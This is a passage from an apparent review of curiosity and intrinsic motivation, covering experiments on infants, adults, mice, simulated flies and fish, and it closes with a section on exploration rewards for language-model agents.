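Infants also lose interest as a sequence goes on, whatever happens in it. Kidd and colleagues therefore used survival analysis, which accounts for the average rate of looking away at each point in a sequence. They tested for the U shape by including the square of surprise, which grows towards both extremes. Each one-standard-deviation increase in this term raised the chance of looking away by 5 percent in the first experiment and 31 percent in the second. The first result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The second was stronger, and the increase rose to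 43 percent when the program also took account of which object had appeared just before.

This is evidence against two of the simplest drives. An infant that sought error should stay for the most surprising events, and one that wanted low error should stay for the least surprising. Kidd and colleagues suggest that infants keep their intake of information at an intermediate rate and avoid wasting effort on what they already know or cannot learn.

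But high surprise in this experiment does not mean that a sequence is unlearnable. With only two outcomes, an event can carry three bits only if it is rare, like the empty box after ten appearances of the truck. A random sequence in which the truck appears half the time carries about one bit per event, close to the level at which infants were least likely to look away. An infant that followed only the U-shaped curve would therefore keep watching the coin display C, like the agent with a set point for surprise.

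The ideal learner's information gain doesn't fit the infants' behaviour well either. An empty box after ten appearances changes the learner's beliefs by 0.55 bits, almost ten times as much as either outcome does after five appearances and five absences. An infant that valued this kind of information would have no reason to look away then. Infants might still be seeking information if they find rare events hard to process, but in that case the ideal learner's information gain is the wrong measure of what they learn.

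The experiments also provide little evidence about very long engagement, because Kidd and colleagues discarded the trials in which an infant watched for the whole minute. These made up only 2.4 percent of trials in the first experiment and 5.4 percent in the second, but they are the trials in which an infant was most likely to have been stuck.

### Leaving when learning slows

Infants can often learn from surprising events, so researchers who measure only surprise can confuse it with the opportunity to learn. In *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning*, Poli, Serino and colleagues (2020) also used an ideal learner, but calculated three quantities from it: how surprising each stimulus was, how predictable the sequence was overall, and how much progress the learner was making. All three helped explain the infants' behaviour.

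*Individual Differences in Infants' Cognitive Abilities* summarises a finding that infants were more likely to look away once the stimuli offered little or no learning progress. An agent that seeks prediction error would not do this if the stimuli were still hard to predict.

This is the closest infant research has come to finding the behaviour of the progress-seeking robots. The weak point is again that the ideal learner's progress stands in for the infant's. Progress also shrinks over time in almost any sequence, as does a baby's patience, so the conclusion depends on how well the statistical analysis separates the two.

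Poli and colleagues strengthened their case by measuring how quickly infants moved their eyes to each stimulus, as well as how long they looked. An infant who has learned where something will appear can look there sooner, so the speed of these movements gives some evidence of learning that doesn't depend on how long the infant keeps looking.

*Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence* later tested whether infants can anticipate that they will have little left to learn. Infants saw many sequences in which the first few stimuli were the most useful for predicting the rest. If they learned this pattern, they should look longer at the early stimuli and be more ready to look away during the later ones. The paper concluded that infants do learn to give the later evidence less weight. Their attention would then be partly forward-looking, and their experience of earlier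 sequences would affect how soon they look away from the next one.

### Whether another look is worth it

The ideal learners in these studies process each event instantly, which leaves it unclear why anyone should look at a single picture for ten seconds. In Cao and colleagues' model, the learner takes a series of noisy samples of the picture. Before each sample, it compares the information it expects to gain from that sample with a fixed amount it expects to gain by looking elsewhere. The larger the expected gain from the sample relative to that fixed amount, the more likely the learner is to keep looking.

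A simplified version shows how this limits the length of a look. Suppose the learner is estimating a single number that describes the picture, such as its size, and the noise in each sample is as large as the learner's initial uncertainty about that number. The first sample then provides 0.5 bits, the next five provide 0.29, 0.21, 0.16, 0.13 and 0.11, and a seventh would provide less than 0.10. If looking elsewhere in the room provides 0.1 bits per sample, a learner that always takes the more informative option looks away after six samples. When the same picture returns, the learner remembers it and has less to gain, so it looks for a shorter time or not at all.

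The full model takes the actual pictures as input. An image-recognition network turns each picture into three numbers, and the learner estimates the average and spread of the picture's category. Earlier models needed researchers to describe the stimuli by hand, which gave the researchers some freedom to choose a description that made the model work.

Cao and colleagues tested 103 infants, aged 7 to 10 months, over video calls. Each infant saw an animated animal up to nine times. Each exposure lasted five seconds, including the opening and closing of a curtain. On the test trial, either the same animal or a new one stayed on the screen until the infant looked away or a minute had passed. The researchers also asked 470 adults to go through similar animations at their own pace, pressing a key to move on.

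Both groups looked less at the familiar animal the more often they had seen it, and looked longer again when a new one appeared. They did not prefer the familiar animal at any level of exposure. Their looking also showed no sign of a U-shaped curve, although this doesn't directly contradict Kidd and colleagues, whose infants watched a stream of changing events rather than a single repeated one. Cao and colleagues accept that a preference for the familiar may exist in other tasks, or may be too small for their study to detect.

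They then replaced the rule that decides when the learner looks away. A rule based on the information the learner had just gained, instead of the information it expected to gain next, fitted about equally well. A rule based on surprise fitted both infants and adults worse, mainly because it predicted their looking at familiar animals badly. Versions without noise or without learning also fitted poorly.

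Surprise probably fails because of a small-scale version of the noisy-TV problem. In the simplified version above, every sample is as noisy as the first, so the average surprise of a sample falls by only half a bit in total, however long the learner looks, while information gain falls towards zero. A learner driven by surprise therefore has much less reason to lose interest in a picture it knows well than one driven by information gain, yet infants do lose interest.

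A second experiment tested the model with its settings unchanged from the first. After eight or nine exposures to an animal, 123 infants saw the same animal again or one of four changes. Compared with the familiar animal, they looked about 40 percent longer at two copies of it, or at a vegetable or fruit. They looked about 20 percent longer at a different animal, a difference just short of statistical significance, and hardly longer at the same animal facing the other way. The model accounted for 66 percent of the variation in infants' looking times and 72 percent in adults'. It underestimated how long infants would look at two copies, perhaps because it represents single objects and does not represent number.

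This is good evidence that information gain describes habituation better than surprise does, at least within one model. It is weaker evidence against other theories. Cao and colleagues couldn't compare their model with those theories directly, because the theories don't specify when a learner should look away.

### Objects that seem to break physical rules

In the experiments described so far, infants could only look. Stahl and Feigenson (2015) also let 11-month-olds play with the objects. *Dogs' expectations about occlusion events* describes how the infants first watched an object do something ordinary or apparently impossible, such as vanishing behind one screen and reappearing from behind another, and could then play with that object and some new ones. Infants who had seen the impossible event explored the object more than those who had seen the ordinary one, and were more likely to learn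 something new about it.

The infants' preference for the object cannot come from novelty, if novelty means how rarely they had seen it, because the other toys were newer. It could come from prediction error, since the object had just violated a strong expectation. It might also come from visible differences between the events. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* points out that possible and impossible events always differ in some visible way, and that psychologists still disagree about whether such differences alone could explain longer looking.

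The infants' handling of the object is harder to explain that way. After seeing a ball seem to roll through a solid wall, for instance, infants tended to bang the ball, as though testing whether it was solid. Information gain predicts this, because banging distinguishes a solid ball from one that passes through things. An error-seeker might also bang the ball to get another impossible result, but an ordinary ball wouldn't produce one.

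Perez and Feigenson (2022) showed some infants an explanation for the strange event, and their interest in the object then fell. If the event had only made the infants more excited, or made the object more attractive, an explanation should have made little difference.

The drop fits information gain and learning progress, because an explained event leaves less to find out. It also fits error-seeking, because an event the infant can explain no longer produces an error. It even fits surprise minimisation with a long enough horizon, as an infant might examine a strange object to make it predictable again. As with the simulated agents, separating these drives would require a stimulus that stays unpredictable, here an object that keeps behaving strangely in the infant's hands with no explanation to find.

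### Slow learning or enjoyment

McMillan and colleagues say that infant tasks rarely distinguish whether a longer look means surprise, interest, confusion or preference. Suppose one infant seeks learning progress and leaves a toy after 16 looks, as the progress-seeker left the patterned display B. A second infant learns everything about the toy at first glance but likes its colours. If this pleasure starts at 0.1 and fades by a tenth with each look, just as the first infant's progress does, the second infant also leaves after 16 looks. Because their looking times are identical, no analysis of those times could show which infant was learning.

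The same ambiguity affects comparisons between ages. Cao and colleagues' model fitted infants best when it assumed more perceptual noise than it did for adults. Independent evidence supports the idea that infants' vision is noisier. But the adults took part online through a platform that pays participants, and they may have pressed the key sooner because they wanted to finish. Since the researchers used the same conversion from samples to seconds for both groups, the adults' impatience could appear in the model as lower perceptual noise.

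How much infants like a stimulus affects how long they look at it. In an earlier study with different pictures, the same researchers could not produce reliable habituation, so they switched to more appealing animations. For their second experiment, they also showed 35 infants the animals, pairs and vegetables without prior exposure, and found no difference in looking. So the longer looks at a vegetable in the experiment itself were not due to a general liking for vegetables.

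Kidd and colleagues also randomly assigned the objects and boxes each infant saw in each sequence, so a preference for particular objects, such as fire trucks, could not have produced their U-shaped curve. Infants could still simply enjoy moderate surprise without learning anything from it. Ruling that out requires a measure of learning that is separate from looking.

In *Individual differences in processing speed and curiosity explain infant habituation and dishabituation*, Poli, Ghilardi and colleagues gave 106 infants aged 8 months an ordinary habituation task and a separate learning task. They used the learning task to estimate how fast each infant processed information and how curious it was. Both estimates helped to explain how the infants habituated, so two infants can look at a picture for the same time for different reasons.

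When infants choose what they see next, researchers can measure more than how long they look. In *Curious Choices* (2024), infants used their gaze to bring up pictures from different categories. Before they switched to another category, they took longer to call up a picture, looked at it more briefly and shifted their gaze more, especially after a run of similar pictures. This is consistent with the pictures providing less and less new information, but infants who had merely liked the pictures and then got bored would behave in much the same way.

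Slightly older children can show what they have learned. In Poli, Meyer and colleagues' *Exploration in 4-year-old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, 102 children played a touchscreen game in which they guessed where characters were hiding. The characters followed predictable but noisy patterns, and the children could switch to another character at any time. The researchers could estimate each child's learning progress from the guesses and compare it with when the child switched. Both learning progress and novelty guided the children's choices, much like the mixture of novelty and information gain that did well in Gruaz and colleagues' simulated worlds.

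## Studies of adults and of other animals

Adults can follow instructions and make hundreds of choices in one sitting, so researchers can give them much the same tests they give simulated agents. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025), Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues built a maze with a version of the noisy television and recorded whether people kept going back to it.

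### A maze with a random region

The maze consisted of 61 pictures, which appeared on a screen one at a time. Each picture had three grey disks below it, and clicking a disk brought up another picture. Six of the pictures formed a path to a goal. At each of the six, one disk led onwards and another led to a trap, from which the only way out was back to the start of the path.

At the fourth picture, one disk led into the random region by bringing up one of 50 further pictures, chosen at random. From any of these, one disk always led back to the path, and the other two brought up another random picture. The region contained no reward.

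Participants had to find a goal five times and earned money each time. They knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but in practice each person could reach only one, which the researchers assigned at random. After the first round, 21 of the 57 people in the analysis had found the 2-franc goal and had good reason to look for a better one. Another 19 had found the 3-franc goal, and 17 had found the 4-franc goal.

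During the first round, people learned to avoid the traps and spent a growing share of their time in the random region. In the later rounds, the 2-franc group took the longest to return to the goal and spent the most time among the random pictures. Their searches were no shorter in the fifth round than in the second. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the random region, although they had no larger reward to find.

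Being lost does not fully explain the participants' behaviour. When the researchers asked them to draw the maze afterwards, at least three quarters drew any given link on the way from the traps to the last picture before the goal, and 30 of the 57 drew every link.

For the 2-franc group, going back was at least partly sensible, since a better goal might have been hidden among the random pictures. Someone who draws 100 times from 50 pictures will miss about seven of them on average. Modirshanechi and colleagues accept that it was rational for this group to keep searching, but argue that it searched too much. The 4-franc group provides cleaner evidence of attraction to the region itself, but the group was small and only some of its members went back.

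The study may also understate how long people can get stuck. The researchers excluded four people who took more than three times their group's average number of actions, on the grounds that they were probably not paying attention. Kidd and colleagues' infant study similarly left out the trials in which an infant never looked away.

### How the models were compared

To find out what drew people to the region, Modirshanechi and colleagues compared three intrinsic rewards:

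- *Novelty* was −log p, where p is the share of all views so far that a picture accounts for.
- *Surprise* was −log p again, but with p as the probability of the picture given the previous picture and the click.
- *Information gain* was the change in the agent's estimates of where each click leads.

*Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the same group, uses a kitchen to illustrate the difference between novelty and surprise. If you know that your fridge is away for repair, the kitchen without it is novel but not surprising.

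Unlike the count-based reward 1/√N, this kind of novelty doesn't fade to zero, because it depends on a picture's share of all views rather than the number of views. A picture that makes up a tenth of all views has 3.3 bits of novelty, and one that makes up a hundredth has 6.6, however long the experiment has run. An agent that visited the 58 non-goal pictures equally often would spend 86 percent of its time in the random region, because 50 of them are there.

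Modirshanechi and colleagues first simulated agents that sought only an intrinsic reward, not money. In the first round, the typical information-seeker reached the goal in 57 actions, the novelty-seeker in 68 and the surprise-seeker in 74, compared with 236 for an agent that clicked at random. In later rounds, the information-seekers spent less and less time in the random region, while the other two kinds spent more and more. By the fifth round, over half of the surprise-seekers failed to reach the goal within 3,000 actions.

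The 2-franc group's steady searching matched none of these patterns exactly. But people also wanted money, forgot things and clicked somewhat at random, so the researchers put each reward into a larger model that allowed for these factors. The model learned separately how much money and how much intrinsic reward each click would lead to, then combined the two with weights that could differ between the groups. The three versions with an intrinsic reward each had 27 adjustable parameters, and a fourth version without one had 19.

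A model with that many adjustable numbers can fit almost any data, so Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted each version to two thirds of the participants and measured how well it predicted the clicks of the remaining third. They repeated this until everyone had been in the test group once, then used the scores to estimate what share of people each version described best. Novelty had by far the largest share, followed by information gain, and novelty also ranked first within each of the three groups. When the researchers ran the same procedure on artificial data generated by each version, it always identified the correct version.

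The fading of information gain probably doesn't fully explain why novelty fitted better. Information gain fitted worse even though the models allowed for forgetting old observations, which always leaves an information-seeking agent something to relearn. For example, if each new click preserves only 90 percent of the old count, the count never rises above 10.

The novelty model was the best of the four, but it may still be a poor one. It predicted a little over 40 percent of clicks in the first round and over 60 percent in the last, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe it as a summary of the data and do not claim that it shows what goes on in people's heads.

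The group's 2021 study, which had 12 participants and a smaller maze, had already favoured novelty over surprise and uncertainty as an explanation of how people explore. That maze had no random region, and people had seen the pictures near the goal least, so seeking novelty led them straight to the goal. The newer maze is a much harder test because seeking novelty there leads people away from the money.

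### Choosing what to learn

Other experiments have let adults choose what to learn, and the results suggest that learning progress influences their choices. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) analysed data from 382 people who played an online guessing game with four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, the player picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether the guess was right.

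In three of the families, the monsters' looks determined what they ate, by rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, their food preferences were random. After 15 compulsory turns with each family, players chose freely among the families for 250 turns. The researchers told about half of the players to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. They gave the others no goal. The table shows how each group divided its turns.

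| Family | Told to learn (%) | No goal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One feature varies and decides the food | 20.6 | 33.0 |
| Two features vary, one decides | 19.3 | 21.4 |
| Two features vary, both decide | 23.2 | 22.2 |
| Random | 36.9 | 23.4 |

The people who were trying to learn spent more turns on the random family than on any other. On these figures alone, they seem to have been seeking prediction error, like an agent that keeps watching a television because it shows unpredictable noise.

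Ten and colleagues then modelled each person's choices using the share of correct guesses in the last 15 turns with a family and learning progress, which is the change in that share between the earlier and later parts of those turns. A model with both fitted better than a model with either alone for 71 percent of those told to learn and 74 percent of the others.

Following learning progress also seemed to help people avoid the random family. Of the players who mainly followed progress, 64 percent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 percent of those who mainly chose whatever they got wrong most often. The latter group increasingly chose the random family after about 80 turns.

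This is good evidence that people respond to changes in their performance, but weaker evidence that progress generally attracts them. The average weight on progress was close to zero in both groups (0.08 and 0.06), but the standard deviation was about 0.64, which suggests that many people were drawn to families where they were improving and many others moved away from them. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* (2024) similarly notes that group averages can obscure the mechanisms behind exploration.

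The measure of progress is also noisy. If each part of the window contains seven or eight guesses, a random guesser's scores on the two parts will differ by about 20 percentage points on average. Some of what the model counted as progress on the random family must therefore have been chance.

In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) looked more directly at when people leave a stimulus. They had 55 students play hide-and-seek with three characters. The chosen character hid behind a long hedge, and the player clicked where it might reappear before it came out. One character's hiding places were widely scattered around a spot that seldom moved. Another's stayed close to a spot that moved often, and the third was in between. Players received no reward for a good guess and could switch characters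 at any time.

Poli and colleagues used a learning model to estimate each player's progress, defined as the error on the previous turn minus the error on the current one. An increase of one standard deviation in progress made a player about 12 percent less likely to leave a character. The character's novelty had no significant effect on leaving, but it strongly affected which character the player chose next. An increase of one standard deviation in relative novelty multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 2.4, while the same increase in expected progress multiplied them by 1.3.

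Learning progress better explained when people left, and novelty better explained what they chose instead. That division would be useful for building agents, but the result about leaving may have a simpler explanation. The measure of learning progress compares only two guesses, so it is low whenever the latest guess was far off. Someone who gave up after a bad miss would therefore seem to be following learning progress.

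The study also can't show how people treat a stimulus they cannot learn, because all three characters followed a pattern. The widely scattered one came closest, since players' errors on it did not fall over time. Players tended to name it as their least favourite. As in the maze experiment, the analysis left out people who might have been stuck, in this case four who never tried a second character.

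Earlier evidence gave less support to the idea that learning progress guides what people choose. Poli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb (2014) offered adults 64 games of varying difficulty. Players moved from easier games to harder ones and preferred new games. Their reports of how much they had improved did not predict what they chose, though self-reports may be a poor measure of progress.

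Researchers also disagree about the formula for learning progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, propose counting a change in performance in either direction as progress. If a character moves to a new spot and a player's error jumps from 0.1 to 0.5, the usual formula gives −0.4, so the player would leave just when there is something new to learn. With the absolute value, 0.4, the player would stay. The drawback is that chance changes in a player's error on a random family no longer cancel out. Every change counts as positive, so the family always seems to offer progress. Chartouny and colleagues call for experiments that could distinguish between the versions.

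### Why the maze and the monsters gave different answers

The experiments disagree less than the papers' titles suggest, partly because they compared different things. Modirshanechi and colleagues did not test a model based on improving performance, although they expect measures of progress to do about as badly as information gain. Participants in the maze did not make guesses that they could get better at. The monster game had few new things to discover, because all four families were familiar after the compulsory turns. A family's novelty then depended only on how often the player had already chosen it. Ten and colleagues therefore left familiarity out of their main model, though progress still mattered when they added familiarity.

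The tasks also differed in whether novelty could bring a reward. In the maze, an unseen picture might have been worth money, so participants could have sought new pictures for the money as well as for their novelty. The 2-franc group had the most to hope for and spent the most time in the random region. In hide-and-seek, the only thing to gain from an unfamiliar character was the chance to predict it.

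The instructions probably explain much of the time that learners spent on the random monsters. The researchers asked them to learn about all four families and announced a test, which implied that there was something to learn about each. A person who believes this and has already mastered the easy families should work on the one they keep getting wrong. Players without a goal spent about a quarter of their turns on the random family, roughly the share expected by chance.

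People in both cases didn't know that they were dealing with noise. Modirshanechi and colleagues told participants that the experiment might or might not involve chance. People who can't rule out a hidden pattern may keep looking for one, even if they would ignore anything they knew to be random. An experimenter could test this by telling half of the participants which region or family is random. If those participants still went back to it, it is very unlikely that they would be doing so to learn.

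Modirshanechi and colleagues point out that the random region also differs from a screen of static. People clicked to bring up each new picture, much as they might change channels or scroll through videos. Their behaviour therefore resembles that of the simulated agents with a remote control, and it doesn't show that anyone would sit and watch static.

### Mice that press for lights

Olsen and Winder (2009) found in *Operant sensation seeking engages similar neural substrates to operant drug seeking* that mice quickly learned to press a lever just to make lights change, without any food as a reward. The mice kept pressing when they had longer access to the lever, and they were slow to stop when pressing no longer changed the lights.

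In 2012 Olsen and Winder varied what the mice saw and heard. The mice pressed no more for a light that simply came on than for no stimulus at all. They did press for lights that flashed for varying times and at varying speeds, together with the sound of a pump, and they pressed more as the stimulus became more complex. This account comes from *Stimulus Complexity and Mouse Strain Drive Escalation of Operant Sensation Seeking* (2020), in which Dickson and Mittleman followed up the work with a longer experiment.

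They tested 91 male mice from two strains for an hour a day over 26 days. Each cage had two levers, one of which never did anything. The other lever's effect depended on the group:

- In the *lights* group, lamps flashed for one of four durations at one of four speeds, all chosen at random.
- In the *levers* group, both levers slid back into the wall for three quarters of a second.
- A third group got both effects at once.
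- In the control group, nothing happened.

A mouse in the lights group could not learn to predict what it would see. With 16 equally likely combinations, each press brought four bits of surprise from the first day to the last. But the levers always moved in the same way, although the time before they could move again varied.

Over the last four days, mice that got both effects pressed more than mice that got lights alone or nothing. Pressing increased during each hour in the both-effects group and the levers group, but held steady in the lights group. In one strain, mice that got lights alone no longer pressed the working lever significantly more than the useless one in any quarter of the hour.

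This is hard to explain by learning progress. After three weeks, the mice must have had almost nothing left to learn about a lever that slides in and out, yet they pressed it more as the hour went on. An agent that seeks learning progress would have had no reason to prefer the working lever once it had nothing left to learn.

Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, cite both mouse studies as evidence that mice enjoy highly variable stimuli whether or not they learn from them, and that this preference can grow with familiarity. The 2012 results fit the first claim. But in the longer experiment, the mice came to press more for the levers, which always moved the same way, but not for the lights, which were random. Mice seeking prediction error should have come to press more for the lights instead.

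Unlike the lights, the levers gave the mice something to hear and feel as well as see, so the experiment can't separate the effect of complexity from that of the number of senses involved. Mice may also like to have an effect on their surroundings, as an agent that seeks empowerment does, and may find moving a lever more satisfying than producing a flash.

Simpler stimuli do lose their appeal. Dickson and Mittleman mention studies in which rats pressed less and less for a plain light over 30 to 60 minutes, and one in which mice lost interest in shapes on a screen within 18 minutes. The same kind of animal can therefore habituate to one stimulus and become keener on another.

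### Approach and retreat

An animal may also leave a stimulus because it is afraid. Akiti and colleagues (2022) placed a new object near one corner of an arena that mice already knew, then let the mice explore freely. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (2025) reports that the mice differed greatly in how, and in what pattern, they approached the object.

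These differences seem to depend more on the mouse than on the object. In *A circuit from the ventral subiculum to anterior hypothalamic nucleus GABAergic neurons*, mice encountered a battery, an acrylic block, a toy aeroplane and a paper clip on separate days. Some mice avoided the objects much more than others did, but each mouse reacted similarly to all four.

When a mouse backs away from a new object, its brain releases dopamine in the tail of the striatum, the rear part of a region that helps select actions. *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling* (2025) reports that mice with a larger release explore the object less. The paper interprets this signal as a prediction error about threat, which mice use to learn what might be dangerous. It attributes hungry mice's greater willingness to explore new objects to a weaker dopamine signal.

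Dopamine responded to the prospect of information in monkeys, but its release in this part of the mouse brain is associated with withdrawal. A researcher therefore can't infer curiosity from a dopamine signal without knowing where in the brain it comes from.

Interventions suggest that the signal contributes to the retreat. *Inhibitory Pedunculopontine Neurons Gate Dopamine-Mediated Motor Actions of Unsigned Valence* notes that mice stop avoiding new things if researchers destroy the dopamine neurons that project to the tail of the striatum. In the paper's own experiment, researchers stimulated neurons that lower dopamine release there. They did so only when a mouse was facing the object from within five centimetres, so the stimulation acted on what the mouse did after reaching it. The mice retreated less but visited the object about as often. The comparison group had only three mice.

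*Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration* uses a model to explain why mice differ in how they explore an object. In the model, mice weigh what they might gain from the object against the harm it might do them. They may differ in how dangerous they initially expect it to be, or in how much weight they give the worst outcomes.

To illustrate the second difference, say a mouse gives the object a 10 percent chance of being harmful, and the outcome is worth −5 if it is harmful and 1 if it is harmless. The average outcome is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so a mouse that goes by the average investigates. A cautious mouse that considers only the worst fifth of outcomes stays away, because half of those outcomes are harmful and their average is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2. If a few uneventful visits lowered the chance of harm to 2 percent, the worst fifth would average 0.4 and the cautious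 mouse would investigate too. But a very cautious mouse may never make those first visits.

Fear and boredom can both end an animal's visit to an object, but they should affect later visits differently. Visits that end in boredom should get shorter, because the animal has less left to learn, while visits that end in fear should get longer as the animal learns that the object is harmless. If both are at work, visits may lengthen at first and then shorten, so a short experiment could record only the lengthening.

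### Models of fish and flies

Another way to identify an animal's drive is to train a simulated animal on an intrinsic reward and see whether its behaviour and internal activity come to resemble the real animal's. Keller and colleagues (2025) trained an agent with a zebrafish's body on an intrinsic reward alone and modelled how the fish alternate between activity and passivity.

Brain recordings suggest one way such switching could depend on prediction error. Kutscher and colleagues describe work by Mu and colleagues (2019), who recorded more than 200,000 cells in young zebrafish. Neurons signalled a mismatch between the fish's movements and what it sensed, and glial cells, which support neurons, added up these signals over time. If a high total makes a fish stop trying, its errors end the activity that produced them, whereas an agent that seeks errors would carry on.

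In the fly study, Kutscher and colleagues trained simulated fruit flies with 20 intrinsic rewards, including the progress reward that Kim and colleagues had tested, disagreement among models, random network distillation and several kinds of empowerment. Ten times a second, each agent chose one of seven actions: walking forward, turning gently or sharply to either side, stopping or grooming. After 50 million choices in arenas with obstacles and smells, the researchers stopped all learning and compared the agents with recordings of nine real flies.

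Each real fly had walked on a ball in the dark for half an hour with its head fixed in place. Activity in one part of the brain weakly predicted whether a fly would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later. Kutscher's team tested whether they could predict the agents' turns in the same way, first from the agents' internal activity and then from their recent movements. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

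| | Turns predicted from internal activity (%) | Turns predicted from movement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5 | 60.5 |
| DIAYN | 82.1 | 74.7 |
| Never Give Up | 65.4 | 66.3 |

The best overall match was DIAYN, short for "Diversity is All You Need", which rewards an agent for having a set of distinct skills. The agent receives a skill number z, drawn at random, and keeps it for a whole episode. A second network tries to guess the number from what the agent senses, and the reward is

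r = log q(z | s) − log π(a | s, z),

where q is the probability the second network gives to the right number in situation s, and π is the probability with which the agent chose its action a. The first term rewards the agent for making its skill recognisable, and the second for varying its actions within that skill. Neither requires a world model that predicts what comes next, so this is not a curiosity reward in the sense of rewarding prediction errors or progress.

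Kutscher and colleagues base their conclusion on several comparisons between DIAYN and flies. In both, internal activity was about 1.1 times as good as movement at predicting turns, and it was related to speed and turning in similar ways. Individual flies differ in whether they mostly turn left or right, and DIAYN's nine skills varied about as widely. An untrained version of the agent did not produce this variety.

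The match depends on which figures are compared, though. DIAYN reproduces the ratio of the two percentages, but its turns are much more predictable than a fly's. Never Give Up, which the paper classes as a curiosity method, is closer to the flies on both percentages. The ratio partly reflects the 50 percent floor. If only accuracy above chance is counted, internal activity predicts turns 1.6 times as well as movement does in the flies, 1.3 times as well in DIAYN and 0.9 times as well in Never Give Up, so DIAYN is still the closer of the two.

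The test of individual differences also favours methods with skills. DIAYN ran once with each of nine skills, while a curiosity method without skills ran nine times with the same fixed policy, so its runs could differ only by chance. Training nine separate agents per method would allow a fairer comparison with nine flies.

Stopping the learning before the test puts curiosity rewards at a further disadvantage, because they are meant to guide an agent while it learns. Testing a policy frozen after the reward has faded therefore reveals little about what that reward does in a young animal. Agents trained with nine of the 20 methods made no turns in the test or turned only one way.

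A match of this kind proves that DIAYN's reward is enough for an agent with this body and these seven actions to develop fly-like turning, and internal activity that anticipates it, without any fly data or outside reward. It doesn't prove that flies compute anything like that reward. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that evolution may have given each fly one fixed strategy and spread different strategies across the population. In that case, the reward would describe what evolution achieved, and individual flies would not need to pursue it.

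The flies walked in darkness with nothing to find, so the experiment also does not show what keeps a fly at a stimulus or makes it leave. The simulated arenas already contain sources of smell, so researchers could measure how long agents with each reward stay beside a steady source and beside one that fluctuates at random, then offer real flies the same choice.

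## Language-model agents

A language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), based on the text available to it, called its *context*. Developers first train it by adjusting its internal weights to lower its average surprise at real text. To build an agent, they add a program that carries out the commands the model writes and adds the results to the context.

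The training therefore minimises surprise in the technical sense, but only by changing the model's predictions on text that the developers chose. The model cannot switch to easier text, so it does not learn to prefer text it can predict.

Suppose a coding agent can either run a test that it expects to pass or open a log file whose contents it cannot predict. Developers do not usually reward such an agent for how surprising a result is. Its choice depends on patterns in its training text and on later training, which rewards it for things like solving tasks. It may act like a curious programmer because curious programmers wrote some of that text. It would have a drive to seek or avoid prediction error only if some of its reward depended on its predictions.

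### Five conditions for a curious agent

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, which Schmidhuber co-wrote, argues that current language-model agents explore at random rather than out of curiosity. A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed. Developers can get more varied output by sampling less likely tokens, generating many answers and keeping the best, or searching through branches of reasoning. These methods change which outputs the agent gets from the model, but they don't improve the agent's predictions about its environment.

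The paper proposes five conditions for calling an agent curious. They apply to the whole system, including any memory outside the model:

- *Predict the environment.* The system predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions.
- *Update from interaction.* These predictions improve during an episode because of what the system observes.
- *Act to learn.* The system chooses actions partly for the improvement it expects from them.
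- *Retain the improvement.* What it learns remains available after the observations have left the context.
- *Choose what to investigate.* The system decides for itself what to predict. This applies only to open-ended curiosity.

Suppose an agent studying a new material has four equally likely hypotheses. An agent that only samples might test them in any order. A curious agent would run an experiment that would rule out two of them, which provides one bit of information, and skip an experiment that should come out the same under all four.

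According to the paper, many methods that developers call curious fail the first condition because they measure the model's own output. A reward for unusual answers makes the answers more varied but doesn't require the agent to predict the results of its actions. The paper also criticises agents that store notes on past failures, because they don't choose actions to improve a prediction. Systems for automated research, such as AlphaEvolve, work on problems that people have set.

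The paper considers three objections. The first is that a model already learns within its context window, since its predictions improve as observations accumulate there. The paper accepts that this may satisfy the conditions on predicting and updating. But the agent doesn't choose its actions to improve its predictions, and it loses the improvement when the observations leave the window. The second objection is that agents with tools already interact with an environment. The paper replies that interacting is not the same as learning to predict. The third is that reinforcement learning changes the weights. The paper replies that this usually happens between training episodes, too late to affect what the agent investigates next.

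The condition on retention is debatable, because an agent that investigated a codebase for a day and then forgot it would still have spent the day investigating. The paper's claim about current agents is also stronger than its method allows for computations hidden inside a model. For those, the paper says only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, and it suggests behavioural tests, such as offering an agent actions that are equally useful for its task and seeing whether it prefers the more informative one.

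Meeting the conditions would not determine how long an agent stays with a stimulus, because the paper allows the expected improvement to be measured by prediction error, information gain or learning progress. WorldLLM, a system that the paper says meets the first four conditions, worked best with prediction error as its reward. An agent with that reward could learn a great deal and still end up at the coin display.

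### Paying for unlikely answers

Developers often train models to reason by having them write several answers to a problem and making the correct ones more probable. This can make the answers too similar, so that the model stops finding new approaches. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE* (short for "Curiosity-Driven Exploration"), added a bonus for answers that the model itself finds unlikely:

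B = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token),

where T is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. The total reward is

r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB),

where r is the reward for correctness. The settings κ and α limit and scale the bonus, and the weight ω shrinks during training.

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, ω and α are 1, and the bonus is at most 0.5, then a familiar answer with B = 0.1 receives 1.1 if right and −0.9 if wrong. An unusual answer with B = 0.4 receives 1.4 if right and −0.6 if wrong. Unusual correct answers therefore receive the highest reward, and confident mistakes the lowest.

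On four sets of mathematics problems, the bonus raised the average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, from 48.2 to 50.6 percent. Keeping the bonus at full strength throughout training left the average at 48.2. The best schedule kept the bonus high at first and then removed it abruptly.

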